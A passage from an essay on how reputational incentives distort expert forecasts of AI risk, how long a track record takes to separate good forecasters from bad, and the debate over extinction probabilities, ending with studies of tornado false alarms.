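Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require able experts to see the same thing, except in degenerate cases. If the signals in this example are independent and the prior risk is 50%, the second witness is exactly indifferent. If the prior risk is instead 55%, the second witness will think danger more likely than safety after hearing the first witness's warning, whatever their own signal, and will repeat it.

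An official who hears two warnings should therefore ask whether the second witness would have agreed with the first regardless of their own evidence. In the example with shared signals, one honest warning raises the probability of danger to 70%, and a second raises it to 82%. If the second witness was bound to agree, the probability stays at 70%. When Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn gave senators similar dates for automated AI research, their agreement added evidence only to the extent that each had reached his view separately.

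### Shading and exaggerating numbers

Asking forecasters for a number instead of a yes or no helps less than one might hope. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) studies forecasters who have both shared public information and their own private information, and who want to seem well informed. Suppose the public consensus is that some AI capability is ten years away, while a forecaster's private evidence alone points to four. If both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is seven years.

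If a forecaster announces seven years, an official who expects honesty will infer that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to four. But the forecaster expects the truth to be about seven, so that evidence will probably look three years off. The forecaster would look better informed if the official believed the evidence had pointed to seven. To give that impression, the forecaster must announce 8.5 years, halfway between seven and the consensus of ten.

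Once officials know that forecasters shade their forecasts towards the consensus, they stop taking the figures literally. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, a forecaster can credibly say only whether their private evidence points to an earlier or a later date than the consensus. The adviser in Sobel and Crawford's model is similarly limited to saying "low" or "high", although here nobody disagrees about policy. The problem would disappear if there were no public information to shade towards. It also weakens when forecasters know how good they are, because a forecast far from the consensus can then signal that the forecaster is confident in their own evidence.

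Competition, by contrast, pushes forecasters away from the consensus. In the same paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed a contest with very many forecasters in which the most accurate split the prize. Few rivals will be right if the truth turns out to be far from the consensus, so a forecaster gains by moving away from it and loses only a little accuracy. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined the desire to win such a contest with the desire to look well informed in one model. When only the contest matters, their formula gives the private evidence in the example a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the forecaster announces about 6.3 years instead of seven.

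This kind of exaggeration does less harm than shading, because an official who knows the size of the distortion can correct for it. Marinovic and his co-authors suggest that judging forecasters only against each other may therefore produce more informative forecasts than judging each one's absolute accuracy. The motives to exaggerate and to shade cancel exactly only by coincidence.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) describes a setting in which an expert who wants only to be chosen does best by telling the truth. A judge with rough knowledge of the subject must choose between this expert and a quack, who also wants only to be chosen. If one claim contradicts what the judge knows, the judge picks the other. If neither does, the judge picks the more extreme claim, which offsets the advantage of sounding plausible. If the judge tossed a coin in such cases instead,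 the expert would be tempted to sound moderate. The result assumes that one speaker knows more than the other, so it doesn't help a committee that hears two equally ignorant witnesses.

### The first forecast and the later ones

Forecasters who return to the same officials also have to decide how much to revise their earlier forecasts. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) found that a manager who wants to seem a fast learner first exaggerates new information and later becomes unwilling to act on it.

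Suppose the consensus forecast of a date has a typical error of five years. Able forecasters get evidence with a typical error of 2.5 years, and poor ones get evidence with a typical error of ten. If all are honest, an able forecaster's first estimate will typically differ from the consensus by 4.5 years and a poor one's by 2.2. When a second piece of evidence of the same quality arrives, the able forecaster will typically revise by 1.5 years and the poor one by 1.8. Because able forecasters start further from the consensus and revise less, a forecaster who wants to seem able will start too far from it and then revise too little.

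This model requires that forecasters know their own ability and that their audience judges them before the truth comes out. Long-range AI forecasts may well meet both conditions. The model also requires that each new piece of evidence add less than the last. Valsecchi describes a 2007 model by Li in which changing one's mind can be a sign of ability, provided that able experts' information improves faster than other people's. If an official treats every revision as an embarrassment, forecasters will revise less often, even when they have good reason to.

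### The fear of looking biased

To show how an unbiased adviser can fear looking biased, Morris gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

In the earlier example of Morris's model, the adviser's signal is right 80% of the time, and there is an even chance that the adviser always warns. If an unbiased adviser is honest, a warning that proves right lowers the official's trust from 50% to 44%, because biased advisers give such warnings more often. A warning that proves wrong lowers it to 17%. A reassurance raises it to 100%, even if the reassurance proves wrong.

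An unbiased adviser with a danger signal therefore has to choose between influencing this decision and influencing later ones. With these numbers and the losses in Morris's two-period model, it is worth hiding the warning if the later decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the present one. The adviser hides it out of concern for good policy. Giving more weight to later decisions helps to deter a dishonest adviser, but it can also lead an honest one to withhold a warning. Morris proved that if the concern for reputation is strong enough, the official learns nothing from either kind of adviser.

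Whether a forecaster is tempted to overstate or understate a danger depends on which bias the official suspects. A safety researcher has a reason to play down a danger when senators think that safety researchers always predict doom, while an AI company's scientist has a reason to exaggerate it when they think that company staff always reassure. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) found that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

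*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which an expert's concern for reputation destroys all the value of their services. In Wolitzky's presentation, a car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Good mechanics want to do the right repair, while bad ones always replace the engine. Future motorists see which repairs a mechanic has done but never learn what the cars needed.

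Motorists stop coming to a mechanic who has replaced enough engines in a row. A good mechanic who is one engine short of that point has a reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away one repair earlier. The same reasoning then applies to the repair before that, and so on, until nobody hires the mechanic at all. If the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth -2, this happens whenever the mechanic's discount factor is above 0.75, however rare bad mechanics are. The calculation assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know is good.

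A safety forecaster whom committees can stop inviting is in a similar position if officials remember the warnings but can't find out which were justified. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identified the main conditions under which reputation is harmful. The listener must be free to stop dealing with the expert, and every useful action open to the expert must risk looking like something a bad expert would do. An agency with a legal duty to read every incident report does not meet the first condition. Ely and Välimäki also showed that the loss is avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives, which is more likely to be true of a permanent agency than of a committee chair about to retire.

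### Cautious and over-simple advice

Eminent advisers may be cautious in order to protect their reputations. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert recommends either a risky option, which reveals whether the advice was good, or a safe one, which reveals nothing. If a success would raise the expert's reputation as much as a failure would lower it, the expert recommends the risky option whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A famous expert might lose 2 units of reputation from a failure but gain only 0.5 from a success, which raises the required chance to 80%. A bonus worth 1.5 units for success would bring it back to 50%.

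The result depends on failure hurting eminent experts disproportionately. What it means for AI depends on which option reveals whether a model is dangerous. Releasing the model does, while holding it back does not, so on this view famous advisers will be too slow to call a model safe.

Experts can also leave out detail to avoid being judged. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) compares blanket advice ("take the action") with conditional advice ("take it if you see this sign"). The sign is useful only if the expert is competent, so conditional advice tests the expert's competence. In one example, the official initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the expert is competent. Blanket advice is right half the time, and the result doesn't change the official's estimate. Conditional advice is right 60% of the time, and the estimate rises to 37.5% after a success or falls to about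 6% after a failure.

If the official keeps only experts whose standing has not fallen, an expert who gives conditional advice has a 40% chance of being dismissed. The expert will then give such advice only if keeping the job is worth at most a quarter as much as being right once. Telling a ministry to license all advanced models is less risky for a forecaster than naming the test result that should trigger a licence, although naming the test result is more useful.

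### What economic forecasters do

Economic forecasters are useful for testing these theories because their forecasts can be checked against actual results every year. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of annual US growth that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004, from a panel that grew from about 20 to more than 60. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that an honest forecaster would have given it. Their summary statistics imply that when a forecast was one percentage point above average, growth was only about half a point above average. The forecasters were exaggerating, as the contest theory predicts, rather than shading their forecasts.

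The 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 years of growth, so the evidence is thinner than their number suggests. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who sincerely overrated their own information would produce the same pattern. Honest differences between economic models could also make the exaggeration look larger than it is. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey, where forecasters can't gain fame because they are anonymous. This is evidence against fame as the explanation, although people in the industry told them that forecasters often submit the same numbers to anonymous and named surveys.

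Marinovic and colleagues review studies of financial analysts, which have mixed results. Two found that analysts put too much weight on private information when forecasting company earnings. In another, markets reacted more strongly to stock recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if analysts usually herd. Several found more herding among inexperienced analysts, who still have a reputation to earn. Lamont found in 2002 that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. This is roughly the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's model, in which people make more extreme estimates early on. However, their model describes one person repeatedly estimating the same unchanging quantity, so comparing older and younger forecasters does not test it directly.

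Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen had predicted economic variables surprisingly well. The dustmen had no reputation as forecasters to protect, but one group's success is not much evidence that this makes forecasts better.

### Alarmism or understatement about AI

None of these studies covers AI forecasters, but the theories make different predictions about them.

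| What the forecaster wants | Likely effect on AI forecasts | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| To seem able to an audience with a settled view | Forecasts move towards that view, which means understatement before a complacent audience and alarmism before a worried one | On average the truth is further from the consensus than the forecast was |
| To be the only one who was right | Early dates become earlier and late dates later | On average the truth falls between the consensus and the forecast |
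| To seem a fast learner | A bold first forecast, then too little revision | One revision predicts another in the same direction |
| To avoid looking like an alarmist | Honest forecasters understate the danger | They give higher risks in private than in public |
| To avoid looking like an apologist for industry | Honest company staff overstate the danger | They give lower risks in private than in public |

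The contest theory is the most natural explanation for alarmism, but it predicts that sceptics will exaggerate too. It would bias forecasts towards alarm overall only if most forecasters' private evidence pointed that way, or if officials and journalists listened mainly to the most frightening forecasts. The model may also understate the temptation to exaggerate, because its prize goes only to forecasters who prove right, whereas an AI forecaster can win attention years before anyone can check the forecast.

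Wanting to look well informed should affect forecasts most when nobody can check them. Marinovic and colleagues note that if the outcome could never be observed, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the prior belief. An official should therefore expect such forecasters to give conventional probabilities of extinction. Someone who gives an unusually high or low figure either believes it or wants something other than a reputation for accuracy, such as attention or a change in policy.

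Comparing public forecasts with outcomes can reveal exaggeration, but it cannot show whether the forecaster was competing for attention or was sincerely overconfident. Private forecasts would help distinguish the two. An overconfident forecaster would give a colleague the same forecast, or bet on it, while one competing for attention would privately give a forecast closer to the consensus.

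## How long a record does it take to tell a good risk forecaster from a bad one?

An official who wants to reward the better of two forecasters can compare them with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. By Bayes' rule, an official who initially trusted both equally should favour one over the other at odds equal to this ratio, then multiply those odds by a new ratio after each further outcome. Odds of 20 to 1 mean about 95% trust in one of the two, which is a reasonable standard for being fairly sure.

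### Catastrophes, five-year forecasts and short questions

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The worried forecaster then gives a quiet year a probability of 90%, and the sceptic gives it 99%, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. An official who starts at even odds would need 32 quiet years to reach odds of 21 to 1 and be fairly sure that the sceptic was nearer the truth. A catastrophe in any year would multiply the odds by 10 in the worried forecaster's favour, cancelling about 24 quiet years.

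| Sceptic's annual risk | Worried forecaster's annual risk | Quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Quiet years that one catastrophe would cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 1% | 10% | 32 | 24 |
| 1% | 2% | 296 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 332 | 254 |

When both forecasts are low, the wait is very long, even if one is ten times the other. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Against a sceptic who says 1% a decade, the arithmetic matches the second row with decades in place of years, so the official would need 32 quiet decades. An official who at first trusts the worried forecaster ten times as much as the sceptic would need 56 quiet years in the second row instead of 32.

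Bolder forecasts about a single event don't help much either, as the example of Kokotajlo and the sceptic showed. If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the odds that the second is the better forecaster rise by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8.

The official could ask several such questions. If the sceptic's 10% is right, nine in ten of the events will not happen and one in ten will. Each event that does not happen multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and each that does multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The average gain per question, in natural logarithms, is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or 3.0, so the official needs about eight questions. Asking them one after another would take 40 years. Asking them all at once would take five, but eight questions would be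 enough only if the events were largely independent, and most forecasts about AI depend on the same few trends.

Short-term questions give the official more to count. Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions, and the official wants to know whether this person is right 70% of the time or only 60%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7 / 0.6, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.4. A forecaster who really is right 70% of the time will typically get 98 of 140 questions right and 42 wrong. The odds are then

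(0.7 / 0.6)^98 × (0.3 / 0.4)^42 ≈ 21.

So it typically takes about 140 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1, and a forecaster answering three a week could finish them in under a year. But 98 correct answers out of 140 is only the typical result, and with slightly worse luck the same forecaster would fall short. For a 90% chance of reaching those odds, the official needs about 370 questions.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the correlation between any two of a forecaster's successes is only 0.1, 140 questions provide as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that number above ten. Someone who correctly expected fast progress in AI might get 50 questions about test scores right for that one reason.

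### Passing a test without knowing anything

A long record can also mislead an official who judges it by calibration alone. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of a place where dry and wet days alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of those days. Another, who says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet one, is badly calibrated, since it never rains after "10%" and always rains after "90%". But the second forecaster is much more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), reflects this. Lower is better, and the second forecaster scores 0.01 while the first scores 0.25.

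In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated over time whatever the weather does. In their proof, the forecaster plays a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster knew the opponent's probability of choosing rain each day, they could become calibrated by announcing it, suitably rounded. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that the forecaster has a strategy that works against every opponent, even without knowing those probabilities. The strategy must be partly random, because an opponent who could predict each forecast could choose rain whenever it was below 50% and sunshine whenever it was above.

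In 2003 Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and is very unlikely to fail someone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. He showed that a person who knows only how the test works can pass it too. In the simplest case, the test uses a single forecast. Any probability the forecaster announces might be the true one, so a test that seldom fails experts will seldom fail anyone. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of possible tests.

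Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that there are tests ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but that these tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet seen. An official would need to know what a forecaster would predict for 2030 after every possible course of events up to then. Their paper *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) studies experts who invent theories to gain a reputation for knowledge. According to Foster and Vohra, it describes a test that eventually catches an ignorant forecaster, though this can take an extremely long time.

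These theorems concern the worst case, in which the official knows nothing about how the world works and the forecaster can carry out very complicated calculations, so they don't make track records worthless. Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a problem so hard that commercial encryption relies on it. Stewart showed that an official with some prior beliefs about the process can generally run an effective test, though it has a small chance of failing a real expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) restricts the expert to theories that can be learned from data. The expert must then name a date by which they will know enough to make a sharp, testable prediction. This allows a test that an expert who knows the process will pass and an uninformed one cannot.

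Actual pundits seem to be much less well calibrated than the theorems show they could be. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time, and optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy ones that came true 15% of the time. If a rival had said 12% whenever the pessimists said 70%, about four independent questions would have been enough to give an official odds of 20 to 1 in the rival's favor. Very bad calibration is therefore strong evidence of a problem, even though good calibration is only weak evidence that a forecaster knows much.

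### Comparing rivals

Officials do better when they compare forecasters with each other. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time, to any desired precision. The test is essentially the likelihood ratio. If it fails to pick the informed expert, the two experts' forecasts must have been close nearly all the time, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

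In the place with alternating weather, the forecaster who always says 50% passes the calibration test. The rival who says 10% and 90% gives each day's actual weather a probability of 90%, so the odds in the rival's favour are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 each day and pass 20 to 1 on the sixth day. A charlatan judged alone only has to match their forecasts to the observed frequencies, but one compared with an informed rival has to give as much probability to what actually happens as the rival does.

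Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, set three conditions for a fair comparison of two forecasters. It should depend only on the forecasts and not on who made them. It should almost never strongly favour one forecaster if the other's probabilities are true. It should also leave each forecaster some chance of winning when events occur that they thought likelier than their rival did. They proved that essentially only the likelihood ratio meets all three conditions. If one forecaster's probabilities are true, the chance that the likelihood ratio ends up favouring their rival by 20 to 1 or more is at most 5%.

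A forecaster can win such a comparison without being good. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, the chance of rain is 50%, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. The comparison will soon favour the first, although both are wrong. This matters for AI because nobody can claim to know the true annual probability of a catastrophe. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) point out in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that if none of the experts is informed, they can game Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test together.

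Their own test checks outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. If one expert says unemployment has a 40% chance of rising whenever another says 30%, the share of those occasions on which it rises cannot match both forecasts. Two ignorant experts will almost never both pass a strict version of the test unless they coordinate their forecasts, but that version also fails some real experts. AI forecasters who read the same papers and talk to each other may also coordinate without meaning to.

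Comparing two forecasters also requires questions on which they disagree. They may agree exactly about what AI will be able to do next year, while one puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 10%. The likelihood ratio between them will then be 1 on every short-term question, and an official could score thousands of their forecasts without learning anything about whose extinction figure to believe.

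### The case against using extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar events for AI. Forecasters have tried to use the extinction of other species and the industrial revolution, but these are no guide to whether people could lose control of a superhuman machine. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory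 covers technological progress and government. That leaves forecasters with their own judgement, which varies enormously from one to another.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

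They argue that a good record on other subjects does not make the estimates credible. If someone who had predicted elections very accurately announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take the announcement seriously because of that record. They also argue that exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. In their example, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that an official would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better one would lead on a standard logarithmic score.

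Narayanan and Kapoor's number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest would add nothing because the forecasters would agree on them. An official could perhaps collect 1,000 such questions about bank failures or industrial accidents. Exaggeration of ordinary rare events is therefore much easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but this doesn't help with extinction forecasts unless accuracy about bank failures carries over to them. Their example of the election forecaster and the aliens is a better argument than the number of questions required.

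Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters' errors tend to overstate the risk. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons for underestimates only in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible political position, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

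When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026, they wrote that the estimates were "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. In a new preface, they warn policymakers that these figures, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast they see, do not come from a validated model or method. They object to probabilities of extinction, but think that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan advises an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI.

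Officials can also misread the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her outlook techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the spread of the estimates. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her view that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But the estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. The figures she compares include a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 and a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless.

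### Whether officials can do without a number

The most common reply is that officials act on a probability whether or not they state one. If a precaution would prevent a catastrophe and do a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1%. A government that refuses it is therefore acting as if the risk were lower. Kavaler and Smorodinsky make the same point about experts in general, arguing that someone who dismisses their only expert has to rely on their own untested beliefs.

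Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, applies this to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in the argument. She notes that calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast, and a vague one. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, again without a validated method, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

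This reply shows that officials have to judge whether a risk is above or below some level, but not that a forecaster's figure is better than the official's own guess. Whose figure is better may hardly matter for precautions worth taking even at low risk. Both groups' median estimates in the tournament are above a threshold of 0.1%, while neither median would justify a precaution worth taking only above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high, which the essay doesn't answer.

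Exact figures are dangerous because a small change in an unsupported number can justify almost anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If the true reduction were a thousandth of that, the expected number would be about 8,000, and no one could tell from a track record which reduction was right. Gowers doesn't claim to know the reduction, and he says he joined partly because he is unsure how much to worry.

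More fundamentally, a probability of extinction usually includes a guess about what governments will do. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, yet cancelling the mission would be a terrible mistake. An official deciding on a precaution needs one estimate with the precaution and one without it, and a single figure cannot supply both, even if it is accurate.

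Hickman's best argument concerns events that would come before a catastrophe. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. They also disagree about whether AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and the worried person 80%. If the attack happens, the odds move towards the worried person by a factor of 80. If it doesn't, they move towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.99 / 0.2, or about 5, which is about the same shift as 17 quiet years produce in the earlier example of 1% and 10%. The official learns who understands AI-enabled cyberattacks better. How much that bears on extinction depends on how closely the two risks are connected, and the forecasters would have to agree on that beforehand.

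*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project, involving Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which might tell them something about the larger risks. The systems gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill around a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. Astronomers extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones in a similar way, but they know that the same physics governs both, whereas fraud committed with AI may have very little in common with a loss of control over it.

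Hickman also cites the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an event that forecasters handled well even though it had no obvious precedents. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some newspapers were still saying that it wouldn't happen. This is fair evidence that unusual events can sometimes be predicted, but it is one case, chosen after the outcome was known. The likelihood ratio between the 70% forecast and a rival's forecast of 30% on the same day is also only 2.3.

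### When the same warning comes every year

Scott Alexander, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, defends people whose warnings have not yet come true. In his example, a patient wants to try a new drug, and the doctor says that 100 mg may not be safe. The patient takes it without harm, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks that if something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction merely because nothing happened.

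When the stated risk is low, a few cases in which nothing happens are only weak evidence against the forecast. For example, one theory might give a 2% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in response to each new arms delivery to Ukraine, while another gives no chance. After three deliveries without a nuclear attack, someone who started with even odds between the theories should still give the first a 48.5% chance of being right.

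Low-probability warnings can be worth heeding even when most are false alarms. If a catastrophe would do a hundred times as much harm as a precaution, an official should act whenever the risk is above 1%, and should expect up to 99 false alarms for every real danger. An official who thinks the catastrophe would do only ten times as much harm should act when the risk is above 10%, and will find many of the same warnings a waste of effort even if the forecaster is honest and accurate. If the forecaster states a probability, each official can apply their own threshold.

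Alexander uses an imaginary pundit, Penny Panic, to address the worry that this excuses endless alarms. Before every election, she says that a Republican victory will end American democracy. He gives two reasons to treat her differently from the doctor. A drug must become toxic at some dose, but nothing makes it certain that democracy will end at some election. She should also lose trust at a rate that depends on the probability she states, quickly if she says 98% and slowly if she says 2%.

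The table shows how this works for an official who starts out trusting the forecaster and a rival equally. The rival says every time that there is no danger.

| Probability stated in each warning | Trust in the forecaster after 5 false alarms | After 20 false alarms | False alarms needed for odds of 20 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 299 |
| 10% | 37% | 11% | 29 |
| 50% | 3% | Almost none | 5 |

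Someone who warns of a 50% risk every year will therefore lose nearly all trust within five years, and Alexander's argument does not prevent this. At 1% a year, losing that much trust would take about three centuries. Forecasters can protect their reputations by stating lower risks, but a lower risk gives an official less reason to act. The worry about endless alarms is most justified when a warning has no number. A forecaster can repeat "AI could soon cause a catastrophe" every year without hurting their reputation, because no one can work out how surprising the years without a catastrophe are. The calculation also assumes that officials did not act on the warnings. If they did, a year without a catastrophe counts for less against the forecaster.

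Alexander's other distinction, between dangers that must eventually come and those that need not, fits some AI risks better than others. He wrote that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can break into a company's systems. People who warned of this too early were still right to expect it. But he claims only that AI must eventually become powerful. Sceptics dispute whether powerful AI would kill everyone, so repeated warnings of extinction are less like the doctor's advice than repeated warnings of cyberattacks are.

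The same accounting applies to people who keep predicting that AI is about to stop improving. If a sceptic gives a 40% chance of a halt each year and progress continues for five years, trust in the sceptic should fall from 50% to about 7%, relative to a rival who expected no halt. A sceptic who says each year only that progress "may be slowing" will lose no trust, for the same reason as the forecaster who says that AI could soon cause a catastrophe.

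## Have forecasters in other fields lost standing when their warnings failed?

Bayes' rule shows how much trust a forecaster should lose after a false alarm, but real audiences may withdraw much more, or none. Researchers have studied this most closely with US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

### Tornado warnings

If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using US casualty records from 1986 to 2004 and accounting for differences such as each tornado's strength. They compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average area and one with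 a higher ratio than five in six areas.

That effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people within a month of a severe storm in their county and asked what they had done. Where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents seemed unaware of the ratio. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% said 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas.

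In a regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) did find that people's actual experience of errors partly explained how accurate they thought tornado warnings were. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and said they would be less likely to protect themselves from a hypothetical tornado.

The largest survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), covered 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states and found no such effect. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted neither what residents believed about false alarms nor whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the ratio averaged about 88%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, so the survey had few counties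 with accurate warnings for comparison. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms somewhat reduce protective action in some places, and that most people have little idea how common false alarms are.

Trust can also affect what people count as an error. Trainor and colleagues found that residents with more trust in their local forecasters perceived fewer false alarms. When asked to define a false alarm, the largest group described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, while 35% described an alert issued without good cause. A few said forecasters had lied. Forecasters who make honest mistakes can therefore get a reputation for carelessness or dishonesty.

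The Weather Service responded to its false alarms by issuing warnings less readily. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the forecasters' skill had not changed, but they now used "a higher threshold for warning". As a result, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes.

People can also stop responding to warnings without losing trust in whoever issues them. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* tracked how people moved after air-raid alerts. Their response weakened over time, which the accuracy of the alerts could not explain, and it was weakest after long periods of emergency. A sustained response could have prevented a further 8 to 15% of civilian casualties in the later periods, according to the study's estimates. This looks more like fatigue than a judgement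 about the source, and better accuracy alone would not fix it.

### Numbers, words and advice

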